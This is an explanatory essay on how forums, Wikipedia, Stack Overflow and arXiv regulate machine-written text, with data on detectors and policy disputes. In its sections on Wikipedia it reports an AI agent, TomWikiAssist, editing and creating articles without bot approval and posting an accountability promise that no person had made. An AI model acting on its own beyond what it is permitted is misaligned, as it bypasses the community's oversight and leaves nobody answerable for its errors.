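# How research communities govern machine-written contributions, and what alignment forums can learn from them

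## What is a machine-written contribution, and why do communities regulate it?

A machine-written contribution is a post, answer, paper or review whose wording comes largely from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes prose, code or arguments on request. Because the definition depends only on the wording, it covers an essay that a researcher thought through and a chatbot phrased, but not one that a chatbot thought up and a person wrote in their own words. Since late 2022, communities that publish or debate research have been writing rules for such text.

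Some of these communities host much of the public work on AI alignment, the study of how to make powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. This work ranges from mathematical models of agency to arguments about strategy, and a good deal of it is conceptual argument that no machine can check. LessWrong is an online forum about improving human reasoning and, according to *Welcome to LessWrong!*, has a strong interest in making powerful AI safe. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 and still runs, carries only alignment research. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, describes a small, vetted membership that can post without review. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. arXiv is a preprint server, a public archive for papers that have not been peer reviewed,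 and the main way physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share new work. It had received 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026 (*Monthly Submissions*, 2026).

### How these places check what they publish

Peer review is the slowest check. A journal or conference sends a paper to two or three specialists, who read it closely and judge whether it is valid, new and clear. Preprint screening is much quicker. Before a paper appears on the server, someone checks whether it is scholarly work and within the server's scope. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, aims to post papers within three days, and its *Moderation Policy* states that moderators "do not thoroughly evaluate papers". Moderation means enforcing a site's rules, before or after publication, by rejecting posts, making them less visible or banning rule-breakers. On the EA Forum, moderators read every newcomer's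 first post or comment and choose between the front page, a less prominent "personal blog" and a ban.

In practice, screening and peer review overlap. *Does it feel like a scientific paper?* reports interviews with 14 staff members of preprint servers. They repeatedly stressed that they did not do peer review, but they often applied similar criteria. They also relied on "trust cues" such as the article's format or the author's affiliation. Format is now a poor cue because anyone can use a language model to reproduce the look of a scientific paper with almost no effort.

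### From spelling correction to autonomous agents

AI involvement in a text comes in degrees:

- Spelling and grammar correction. A writer asks a model to point out the grammatical mistakes in a forum post and fixes them by hand.
- Light editing. The model suggests changes to a handful of sentences and the author accepts some of them.
- Translation. The author writes in Norwegian and has the model render the text in English, sentence by sentence.
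- Rewriting. The author hands over a finished draft, and the model merges, splits and reorders its sentences and paragraphs while keeping the facts.
- Drafting from notes. The author supplies a list of bullet points and the model turns them into an essay.
- A whole text from one prompt. The author types a two-line summary, and the model picks the background, the examples and the argument as well as the words.
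- An agent that posts by itself. In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist, an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude, began editing Wikipedia on AI safety and forecasting and created several new articles, as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts.

The step from rewriting to generation matters most for the ideas in a text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) used a model to produce samples of both. For heavy rewriting, the model had to restructure a news article "while preserving all factual content". For full generation, it received a brief introduction and had to select and organise everything else.

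Other researchers divide the range differently. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) sets out six levels, from G0 (no generative AI) through autocomplete, a simple prompt, a detailed prompt and an extended conversation to G5 (a designed multi-step pipeline). These levels do not track human effort, since someone who argues with a model for two hours (G4) may well put in more thought than someone who types a one-line prompt (G2). The students interviewed for *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) described five roles for AI in their professional messages, from corrector to "deliberator", a system that works out what to say and then writes it. According to the study, somewhere along that range the student stops being the author and becomes the reviewer of a text that the system wrote. The students reviewed such text by asking whether it looked like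 AI and whether it sounded like them, neither of which tests whether it is right.

Moderators must decide whether to publish a post and whether to label it, so a rule has to draw a line somewhere in this range, and no place for it is obviously natural. LessWrong's policy of March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, counts a text as "LLM output" if a person wrote it and a model then "substantially" edited it, but not if the model edited it lightly. A footnote to "substantially" reads, "We'll know it when we see it." In a comment on the announcement, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described dictating rough drafts, giving the audio to Google's Gemini along with samples of past writing, and editing the result. Nanda read the rule as requiring a label on several popular posts written this way. The moderators replied that the posts were fine, and one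 of them placed the line somewhere between suggesting changes to scattered sentences and rewriting several sentences in a row.

Translation is hard to fit under any such rule because it changes every word but is supposed to preserve the author's ideas. One physics professor, in an interview for *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025), asked how using a language model differs from pasting in the output of Google Translate. One difference is that people can, and do, ask a language model to improve the text while translating it. A later version of *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* therefore advises authors to write in their own language first and then ask for a word-for-word translation with no rewriting. SocArXiv also permits translation, and its *AI Policy* (2026) warns authors that moderators may ask for the original.

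People who enforce rules on machine writing see the finished text but seldom how it was written. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes this point about conferences that let reviewers use LLMs to polish their reviews but not to generate them. It notes that reviewers polish in private and that an AI-text detector classifies some permitted polishing as full generation.

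### The cost of writing and the cost of reading

A text used to take much longer to write than to read. A long, careful post might take its author a weekend and each reader twenty minutes, so readers could assume that somebody had thought it worth the time. Plenty of long posts were still bad, but the effort of writing them limited their number. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that peer review, always under strain, worked only because human writing speed limited the number of submissions.

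Language models let people produce much more text, but judging it takes readers about as much work as before. The economist Johan Fourie argues that writing technologies reduce the effort of producing candidate text far more than the effort of judging which candidate to keep. According to 404 Media, arXiv gave the same reason when it tightened its rules on review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view rather than mainly report new results). Language models had made papers fast and easy to write, and arXiv was "flooded".

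*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses signalling theory, from economics, to explain why text that takes little effort to produce also damages trust. An action is a credible signal of a hidden quality only if it is worthwhile for people who have the quality but not for people who lack it. If the action has benefit *b*, cost *c*₁ for someone who has the quality and cost *c*₂ for someone who lacks it, the signal works while *c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂.

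Suppose the attention a good post gets is worth twelve hours of work. Someone who knows the subject needs five hours to write the post, and someone who doesn't needs twenty to fake it. Only the person who knows the subject gains by posting, so readers can infer knowledge from the post. If a model halves both times, to two and a half hours and ten, both people gain by posting, and readers can no longer make that inference unless the reward drops below ten hours. If the model reduces both times to the same few minutes, no reward will attract only the person who knows the subject.

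Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a second mechanism, proof of knowledge, which they borrow from cryptography. Some tasks are very hard to do without understanding, so doing them demonstrates understanding. Examiners rely on this when they ask probing questions, and so do forum commenters when they ask an author to defend a claim. This mechanism also weakens once the author can paste the question into a chatbot.

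Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the harm to fall hardest on people outside established networks and institutions. Newcomers lack the reputation that a well-known researcher can still rely on, so they depend more on their text. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher on apologies. People rated an apology as less sincere, and forgave less readily, when its writer had used AI heavily, but not when the writer had used it only to correct spelling or grammar. This gives some support to treating light AI use differently. The result applies only in part to research posts, because the value of a good argument depends much less on sincerity.

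In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern bases a norm for LessWrong on the asymmetry: writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. People may still use AI under this norm, but they should add something before posting, by checking that the references exist, fixing errors or choosing the best of several outputs. Readers have their own chatbots, so an unimproved answer gives them nothing they could not get themselves.

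### Why regulate, and why some would rather not

Of the reasons to regulate machine-written contributions, protecting readers' and moderators' time follows most directly from the drop in the effort needed to write them. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) describes posts that look like good work but contain no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by padding. Readers can't tell until they have read them, and moderators, many of them volunteers, see large numbers of them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejections had risen and that the number of papers held back for a closer look had risen even faster, "a major strain" on staff and volunteers.

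Communities also want someone to answer for errors. arXiv holds the people who sign a paper responsible for all of it, however the text was produced. On Wikipedia, an AI agent ran an account called TomWikiAssist. Its user page carried a promise to "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its additions. Editors blocked the account, but the agent had generated the promise, so they had no person to hold to it. The agent later posted what it said was its operator's name. The Wikipedian points out that editors had no way to verify the name, and that Wikipedia's rules restrict revealing an editor's identity.

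Communities also regulate machine-written text because readers may not know whose view they are reading. LessWrong's moderators compare unmarked LLM text to plagiarism, which they think is bad partly because it misinforms readers about what the author believes. A model that edits a draft adds qualifiers and swaps words, so an author who is asked about a confident sentence may find that they do not hold the view it expresses. The moderators drew on an essay arguing that LLM text is not testimony, which is text that readers can take as its author's own report. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) follows a similar personal rule. He writes anything with an opinion or an "I" in it himself, but lets a model proofread or update documentation, so long as it does not make up reasons for design choices.

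These reasons for regulation support different rules. An accurate, useful post in a model's words, which its author has checked line by line, wastes nobody's time and has someone who answers for it, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how the author thinks. Another author might write a post by hand and repeat a model's false statistic without checking it. A community that bans machine wording to prevent errors will prohibit the accurate post and still allow the false statistic.

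Some members reject the concern with wording. "Who does the actual 'typing' is irrelevant for me," Dawn Drescher wrote in a comment on the EA Forum's policy, adding that busy senior researchers have long had junior colleagues write up their ideas. Brad West argued there that drawing the line at drafting catches good uses and misses bad ones, such as a person who follows a model's faulty reasoning and then writes it up by hand. In the comments on *Welcome to LessWrong!*, a newcomer said it was very hard to organize their thoughts into an essay without AI. A moderator replied, from experience rather than measurement, that people who work this way reliably end up following the model into writing below the site's standard. The newcomer objected that the AI did the talking and not the thinking.

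Nick Laing replied to West that readers can judge an argument from the text but cannot tell from it whose words they are reading, and that they have a right to know. The view that only content matters also has a more practical problem. Readers are short of time, and this view only tells them how to value a post after they have read it. A community can ignore where a text came from if the text is quick to check, but readers need a reason to start working through twenty pages of conceptual argument, and authorship used to provide one.

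### What a rule can act on

A community can base its rules on five things: the wording of a text, the author's declaration, evidence of careless checking, the number of submissions, and who submits them. Most venues combine several of these.

Rules on wording directly target machine-written text. LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, and such a rule can be no more accurate than the detector. Rules that require authors to declare their AI use are easy to run but depend on honesty. SocArXiv may reject a paper if its disclosure is missing or implausible. The EA Forum required disclosure from May 2026 but replaced the requirement with automatic labels on 3 July. Tremlett and Francis report that it did so because authors who had barely used AI were disclosing needlessly, while those who posted generated text played down their AI use.

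arXiv's best-known penalty leaves wording aside and acts on carelessness. Since May 2026 a paper with unmistakable signs that nobody checked the model's output, such as references to works that do not exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers, can bring a year's suspension. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave the reasoning in a post that 404 Media quoted: such evidence means that "we can't trust anything in" the paper. The evidence is hard to dispute, which protects honest authors, but anyone who deletes the leftovers and checks the references escapes.

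Communities can limit how much people submit, or who may submit, without determining how a text was written. arXiv allows each author two new submissions per calendar month, a limit that slows a prolific human as much as a prolific machine. Since 21 January 2026, it has also required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field (Jones, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. LessWrong similarly comes close to banning LLM text from first-time users. Requiring an endorsement replaces the signal that effort used to give with a personal connection, which a capable outsider may not have.

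## What happened when Stack Overflow and Wikipedia banned generated text?

A company owns Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but volunteer moderators do much of the policing. The moderators banned generated text on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. English Wikipedia, whose volunteers write both the articles and the rules, did not prohibit generated text in articles until 20 March 2026. On both sites, volunteers have to decide whether somebody used a model.

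### Stack Overflow's temporary ban

The moderators who happened to be on the site that weekend wrote the ban. They called it temporary because they felt that such a small group had no right to make permanent policy, but they thought the site needed some rule to keep functioning while everyone else debated. In the long debate that followed, moderators deleted over 300 comments from the announcement alone and eventually locked it.

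Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for the ban. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and they were very easy to produce. People without the expertise or willingness to check them posted thousands. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer in detail to find out that it was bad, and the volunteers could not keep up.

The moderators therefore chose to act against "users, rather than individual posts". Anyone they believed to have used a model would face sanctions, even if the posts were otherwise acceptable. Although this looks harsh, if moderators had to show that each answer was wrong before acting, they would again have to do the expert reading that the ban was meant to spare them.

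Moderators still had to work out who had used a model. Readers flagged answers they suspected, and moderators relied on AI-text detectors and their own sense of how generated text reads. The company came to distrust both the detectors and the moderators' judgment.

### The company's instruction and the strike

On 30 May 2023 a staff member at the company that runs Stack Overflow told moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone for posting generated text. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the company did this because moderators' intuition was inadequate and detectors were demonstrably inaccurate. Moderators could no longer delete posts or ban people on the basis of detector results. The instruction applied across Stack Exchange, the company's network of question-and-answer sites,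 which includes Stack Overflow.

On 5 June, moderators and other users went on strike. In an open letter, they called the instruction a near-total prohibition on moderating generated content. In a passage that DevClass quoted, they said the instruction allowed nearly all such answers, regardless of what a community had decided about them. They also objected that the company had not consulted them.

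The two sides gave very different impressions of the strike's size. The company told Gizmodo that "a small number of moderators (11%)" across the network had stopped some of their work. On Stack Overflow itself, where most of the trouble was, 15 of the 24 moderators had joined by 6 June, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023). Both figures can be true, because many of the network's sites are small and had seen few generated answers. The strikers also had leverage beyond their numbers, because a volunteer group called Charcoal owned SmokeDetector, the tool that caught much of the network's spam, and switched it off.

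Some of the anger predated ChatGPT. In *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter*, jlericson (2023), a former participant, traced the conflict to September 2019, when the company removed a moderator, Monica Cellio, and an employee then discussed the case with a reporter. The chief technology officer apologised within weeks. By 2023 the moderators had little trust in the company, which then told them, without consulting them, that they were punishing the wrong people.

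### Were moderators suspending innocent users?

The company based its case partly on its own tests of detectors. Staff said the detectors had a high false positive rate, wrongly flagging possibly up to 30% of the answers people had written.

How many innocent people this would harm depends on which answers moderators put through a detector. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers are generated and that the detector catches 80 of them. At a 30% false positive rate, it also flags 270 of the 900 human answers, so people wrote 77% of the flagged answers. If moderators instead test only answers that already look suspicious for other reasons, and 800 of every 1,000 of those are generated, the same detector flags 640 generated answers and 60 human ones. In that case, people wrote about 9% of the flagged answers.

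Even 9% is a lot of wrongful suspensions. Testing several answers from the same person may not reduce it much, because a detector's mistakes are not independent. Someone whose natural style resembles a model's will set off the detector repeatedly, so five flags may be little better than one. If the mistakes were independent, the detector would wrongly flag five human answers in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

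The company was right that moderators should not suspend anyone on the basis of a detector's score. But its figure is much weaker evidence that moderators were making mistakes, because it measures a detector working alone. A moderator may also know the programming language, see that the code calls a function that doesn't exist, and notice that the same account posted nine other long answers that morning.

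In their letter, the strikers argued mainly that without moderation, false information and plagiarism would spread through the network and harm readers. That harm is serious, but it doesn't answer the complaint of someone suspended over an answer they wrote themselves. The two sides could both have been right, because wrongly deleting an answer wastes an hour or so of its author's work, while wrongly suspending the author shuts them out and marks them as a cheat. It would have been reasonable to require strong evidence for suspensions and let moderators delete answers on weaker evidence.

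### The settlement and the rule in 2026

Negotiations ended the strike that summer, and the ban stayed in place. The company let each site on the network choose its own rule. On sites that allow generated text, anyone who posts it must still reference it as somebody else's work.

Stack Overflow's rule, as of the 29 July 2026 version, bans all use of generative AI in any content except user profiles, including asking a model to "reword" an answer the author wrote. Under Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete a post they judge to be generated, and its author loses any reputation points earned from it. The author may also receive a warning, or a suspension for repeat offenses.

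Stack Exchange (2024) also reported a trial in which some users saw a banner, before they posted, reminding them that the site did not allow generated answers. Readers flagged fewer of the resulting posts as generated, and the number of answers people wrote did not change significantly. Readers flag posts they suspect are generated, so part of the drop could come from people hiding their use of AI better, but a reminder takes little effort and doesn't accuse anyone.

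One stated reason for the ban, that people who want an AI's answer can easily get one elsewhere, has become more awkward for the company, though. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a sharp decline in traffic to Stack Overflow, probably because programmers now ask an assistant inside their code editor. The company has responded with its own AI products, including a chatbot called AI Assist, so users who may not post AI answers can now get them from the site's owner.

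### Wikipedia starts with the obvious cases

Wikipedia's response began in 2023, when some of its editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and remove bad machine-written text. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder who edits under the name Chaotic Enby, said that they had noticed a pattern of unnatural writing that they could connect to ChatGPT. Some of the articles they found were hoaxes. The project keeps a guide to the signs of machine writing and a noticeboard for reporting suspected cases. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 involved AI.

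Wikipedia's usual deletion process was too slow for generated articles. Removing an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains, while a model can write one in under a minute. In August 2025 editors adopted a new criterion for "speedy deletion", in which an administrator removes a page without discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* described the new criterion as a way to delete bogus articles as quickly as people could generate them.

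The criterion, known as G15, originally covered "LLM-generated pages without human review". *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the evidence it required. A page had to show at least one of these signs, which any reasonable human review would have removed:

- Text meant for the person who prompted the model, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".
- References to works that do not exist and are implausible on their face.
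- Nonsensical citations, such as a paper about beetles in an article on computing.

Editors also had a long list of stylistic signs of generated text, including too many em dashes, overusing "moreover" and describing things as "breathtaking". According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, these signs could not be the "sole basis" for a speedy deletion.

Like arXiv's later penalty for leftover prompts and invented references, G15 posed little risk to honest authors but missed anyone who tidied up the output. Lebleu called speedy deletion a "band-aid". G15 also could not catch a subtler fault that Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, kept finding. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how its staff spot-checked newcomers' work in 2025, at first mainly to make sure that the citations were real. They concluded that generated text often failed verification,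 meaning that the cited source did not support it. Someone has to read the source to discover this.

In August 2026, editors amended G15. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that the criterion now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and includes more technical indicators. The new name no longer mentions human review, which brings the criterion closer to the general ban that editors had adopted in the meantime. The editor who closed the discussion found some ambiguity about how to treat code, such as templates and scripts.

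### Why a general rule took so long

In 2023 Wikipedia editors considered a ban too harsh because the tools could save so much time. Later proposals failed over wording. Vucense's *Wikipedia Bans AI* (2026) quotes Lebleu's explanation that they tried to address "complex, large-scale issues at once". A proposal that sets rules for translation, copy-editing, talk pages and sanctions together gives every editor something to oppose, so a majority can want some rule and still vote down each one proposed.

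On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a minimal first guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), against using language models to write new articles "from scratch". It did not cover adding generated paragraphs to existing articles. A more substantial follow-up proposal failed, but the editor who closed that discussion recorded a consensus for better guidelines in the same spirit.

Opinion then moved quickly. Lebleu told 404 Media, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, that administrators were getting more and more reports about language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Lebleu put forward a text that another editor, Kowal2701, had proposed, and it passed on 20 March 2026.

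404 Media gave the result as 40 to 2, and Vucense as 44 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reported only that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion. The difference matters little, because Wikipedia decides such questions by weighing arguments rather than by formal ballot, and support was at least 95% on either count. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), a news round-up in Wikipedia's community newspaper, called the consensus "SNOW-like", Wikipedia slang for a result so lopsided that further debate is pointless.

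### What the March 2026 rule allows

The rule prohibits using a language model "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copy-edits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia if they follow separate instructions.

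Both exceptions could let a model change the meaning of a text. A model asked to fix grammar may strengthen a claim until the cited source no longer supports it, and 404 Media had already reported errors caused by translation. Editors soon tightened the copy-editing exception. The text that Adair quoted on 23 March allowed "refinements", but the version that Bluerasberry and colleagues printed in April allowed only "basic copyedits". The rule is still looser than Stack Overflow's, which doesn't let authors use a model even to reword their own answers.

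Wikipedia's ban covers the text of articles, so editors can still use models in other ways. For a month, the editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 Thinking check each day's featured article for errors, and it flagged 56 possible ones.

Some editors thought the rule was not strict enough, including David Lovett, a Wikipedia newsletter writer who spoke to Adair. An objection from the other side was that the rule rewards lying, since an editor who admits to using a model is worse off than one who denies it. The Slop's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* attributes this argument to an editor called GreenLipstickLesbian. The Slop is written by AI, so the attribution is unreliable, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it. Any ban on something hard to detect has this effect, and Wikipedia partly offsets it by giving people who admit their AI use a way to have their old edits cleaned up.

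### Why style alone is not enough

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models requires editors to have more than "stylistic or linguistic signs" before sanctioning someone, because some people write like a language model. Editors should consider whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies and what else the person has edited recently.

Wikipedia has a particular reason to be cautious about judging text by its style. Developers have trained language models on its articles for years, and models have picked up the even, impersonal tone that Wikipedia asks its editors to use. An editor who has written that way since 2010 may well sound like a chatbot. Disputes about content are also easier to settle, because editors can open the cited source and see whether it supports the claim, while they might never agree on whether a paragraph sounds generated.

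The protection may not always work in practice. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years' standing reports a false accusation over an article they had mostly written themselves, and says that formal complaints got nowhere. The same editor describes a dispute over an article on Fern Cave, a site important to the Modoc people of California, in which the author had to deny using AI four times. The accuser had apparently put invisible text in a message to trap anyone who pasted it into a chatbot, but it caught nothing. This is one side's account of disputes that were still going on. It does show that a person can escape every sanction and still spend weeks defending themselves, a harm that counts of deleted articles leave out.

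### Removing edits without reading them

When Wikipedia editors catch someone using a language model, they may have hundreds of that person's earlier edits to review. Checking each one against its sources could take far longer than making the edits did. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo such edits without review if certain conditions are met.

The person must be blocked for AI use, be inactive, or have admitted using AI and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise, editors must reach a consensus at a noticeboard. A blocked person must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and must have no appeal under way. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that editors have judged very likely to be generated. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can tag it for deletion, and an administrator checks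 the conditions after five days.

Any editor can restore the material, but whoever does so takes responsibility for it and must check all of it against its sources. In effect, the guideline moves the work of checking from the editors who clean up to whoever wants to keep the text. Good material will be lost whenever nobody cares enough to restore it. The alternative is to leave everything in place until a volunteer has time to check it, but the backlog was the reason for the rule.

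Stack Overflow's moderators made a similar decision in their first weekend, when they chose to judge users instead of posts. Wikipedia adopted a similar approach three years later, with more safeguards.

### German Wikipedia and the missing numbers

German Wikipedia adopted its policy before English Wikipedia did, and Lebleu said that it and Stack Overflow had "paved the way" for the English rule. The editor who described the Fern Cave dispute considers both Wikipedias' policies extreme, and mentions reports that several German editors quit after what they saw as unfair accusations. Nobody has counted those departures, and editors leave for many reasons, so the reports point to a possible risk but don't establish that the policy drove editors away.

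Data on English Wikipedia are scarce too. *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025) published a graph in October 2025 of edits by accounts that administrators had blocked for using language models. The total was doubling about every 100 days, which would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year. But it includes any edits those accounts wrote by hand, and it would also rise if administrators became more willing to block. The graph predates the March 2026 ban, so it cannot show whether the ban reduced machine-written edits.

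In the best-documented case from that month, editors blocked the AI agent TomWikiAssist under an older rule requiring approval for bots, which Wikipedia had adopted long before ChatGPT. The agent's operator eventually came forward. Particle's *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* (2026) names him as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent.

Since then Wikipedia has put more effort into catching generated text as it arrives. An automatic filter has logged possible AI-generated edits since December 2025, and another began checking for AI-sourced citations in September 2026. That month the English site also turned on a tool that warns people when they paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. Like Stack Overflow's banner, the warning reaches people before they break a rule. It will do little against anyone who retypes the text or strips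 the metadata.

### What volunteers can and cannot judge

Volunteers can use their knowledge of the subject to spot an absurd citation or a program that would never run. But they have no special ability to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a fluent, correct paragraph. Experience may not teach them, because guilty and innocent users both deny using generated text, so volunteers rarely learn whether they were right.

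A community could measure how often its moderators mistake human writing for generated text. Nearly everything posted before 30 November 2022 is human-written, so organisers could mix old posts with generated ones on similar topics, remove the dates and usernames, and ask moderators to sort them. The share of old posts that moderators labelled as generated would be their false positive rate. This rate would have been more useful in the 2023 dispute than the company's 30% figure, which described software rather than moderators.

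Until a community has such a figure, it can at least make mistakes easy to undo. Wikipedia does this fairly well for text, since it keeps old versions and lets anyone restore them, but less well for people, whose reputations are harder to restore.

The strike also showed how much these bans depend on volunteers' consent. The company had the formal power to set the standard of evidence, but it needed unpaid moderators to apply it, and they stopped within a week. Wikipedia's editors wrote their own rule and took three years to agree on one they were willing to enforce.

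Alignment forums also rely on small groups of moderators, but the kind of hard evidence used under Wikipedia's G15 would help them less, because a conceptual post may cite nothing. Moderators would then have to judge it by its style and their own opinion of the argument.

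## How do preprint servers limit machine-written papers?

Preprint servers publish papers too quickly for anyone to check each claim against its source, which Wikipedia's editors can do. arXiv, the largest server, has never banned machine-written papers. At first it only asked authors to report their use of AI. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it added restrictions on review articles, position papers, first-time authors, authors who fail to check a model's output, and the number of papers anyone may submit.

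### The first rule: report AI use

arXiv's policy on generative AI dates from January 2023 and is still in force. It treats a language model as one more research tool, like an instrument or a piece of software. Authors must report any significant use of one, following their field's standards for describing methods, and they may not list a model as an author. A mathematician whose model wrote every paragraph complies by saying so and checking the result.

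The policy sets no specific penalty for leaving out the report, and moderators would struggle to impose one because they would first have to show that a model wrote the text. But the policy makes everyone who signs a paper responsible for all its errors, and arXiv later based its harshest penalty on that principle.

### Peer review first for reviews and position papers

On 31 October 2025 arXiv tightened its practice for position papers and review articles (summaries of existing research) in computer science. Its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), requires that a journal or conference peer-review and accept such a paper before its authors submit it to arXiv. Authors have to send proof of acceptance, according to The Decoder, and arXiv will probably reject the paper without it.

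arXiv explained that it used to receive few reviews and that those few were good. By 2025 hundreds were arriving every month, and many were little more than an "annotated bibliography". The new rule leaves journals and conferences to pick out the good ones. arXiv described this as firmer enforcement of old rules, 404 Media reported, but the distinction hardly matters to an author whose position paper would have appeared in September and not in November.

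Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rule would most hurt junior researchers and people who work on AI governance and ethics. An essay on how governments should regulate AI reports no experiment, so it counts as a position paper however much thought went into it. Much conceptual alignment research would count as one for the same reason.

### Did arXiv restrict the right papers?

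arXiv gave no figures for how many reviews were machine-written. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, set out to supply them. They used a language model to sort computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 into reviews (a group in which they included surveys and position papers) and everything else. They then estimated how much of each group was generated. For most of the analysis they used only titles and abstracts, because a contact at arXiv had told them that its first automatic filter does the same.

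They used two detection methods. The first, Alpha, estimates the generated share of a whole group of papers without judging any single one. It relies on the fact that models and people use adjectives with different frequencies. If *P* is the distribution of adjectives in human text and *Q* is the distribution in generated text, a group in which models wrote a share α should follow the mixture

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

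and the method picks the α that makes the observed adjectives most likely. The second method, the commercial detector Pangram, classifies each text separately.

To measure how often the methods gave false positives, Elazar and Antoniak ran both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of them older than ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none. Alpha attributed 13.1% of the reviews and 1.9% of the other papers to models, so its raw figures would have overstated the share of machine-written reviews. They corrected for this with a formula from epidemiology, which estimates the true share as (*a* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), where *a* is the reported share, *f* is the false positive rate and *r* is the recall. With perfect recall, for example, a raw estimate of 30% for reviews would fall to about 19%.

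Both methods found more generated text in reviews, and a steep rise in both groups:

| Estimated share generated | Reviews, 2023 | Reviews, 2025 | Other papers, 2023 | Other papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, corrected | 12.9% | 28.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The Pangram figures for reviews are rough because they rest on only about a hundred reviews a year. To save money, Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on just 100 computer science papers from each month, and about one in eleven was a review.

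arXiv was therefore right that models write a larger share of reviews. But there are far fewer reviews than other papers: about 12,000 in computer science in 2025, against 141,000. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 4,783 of the reviews were generated and 26,801 of the other papers, almost six times as many. (Multiplying these totals by the Pangram shares in the table gives somewhat higher numbers for both, but the ratio is still about six.) They conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

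The estimates probably overstate how often models wrote whole papers. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them. Many authors apparently have a model write the abstract but write the rest themselves. However, the data leave out the papers arXiv turned away, because arXiv would not share data on them. Those may well include the worst machine-written papers.

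The comparison of totals is also less damaging to arXiv than it looks, because a preprint server can't require all research papers to be peer reviewed before it posts them. It can require this of review articles, which spares moderators from checking up to 8% of computer science papers, both human and machine-written. That reduces their work slightly, but the rule doesn't affect most of the generated text.

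The rule affects arXiv's categories unevenly. Reviews make up 2.4% of papers in computer vision and 49.2% in Computers and Society, which covers much of the work on AI ethics and governance. Elazar and Antoniak warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. This is a projection and close to a worst case, since a review can still appear later if it passes peer review. The category also had the highest estimated share of generated papers, 20.2%, so arXiv had some reason to worry about it. But even if all of those papers were reviews, models would have written only 41% of the category's reviews. On these figures, people wrote most of the papers that the rule blocks or delays there.

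This supports the part of Casper's objection that concerns governance and ethics. Elazar and Antoniak also looked papers up in OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research. The topic with the most reviews was "safety research", at 59.7%, although that label may cover more than AI safety. Casper's point about junior researchers is harder to test. Elazar and Antoniak checked 20 of the catalogue's author records by hand and found errors in nine, so they put their results on authors in an appendix, with strong caveats.

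### Endorsements and the one-year ban

The next restriction, in January 2026, was the endorsement requirement for first-time authors. Until then, a new author needed only an academic email address to submit (Gault, 2026). The change may keep out newcomers who generate papers in bulk, but it does not restrict people who already have an account and write papers with a chatbot.

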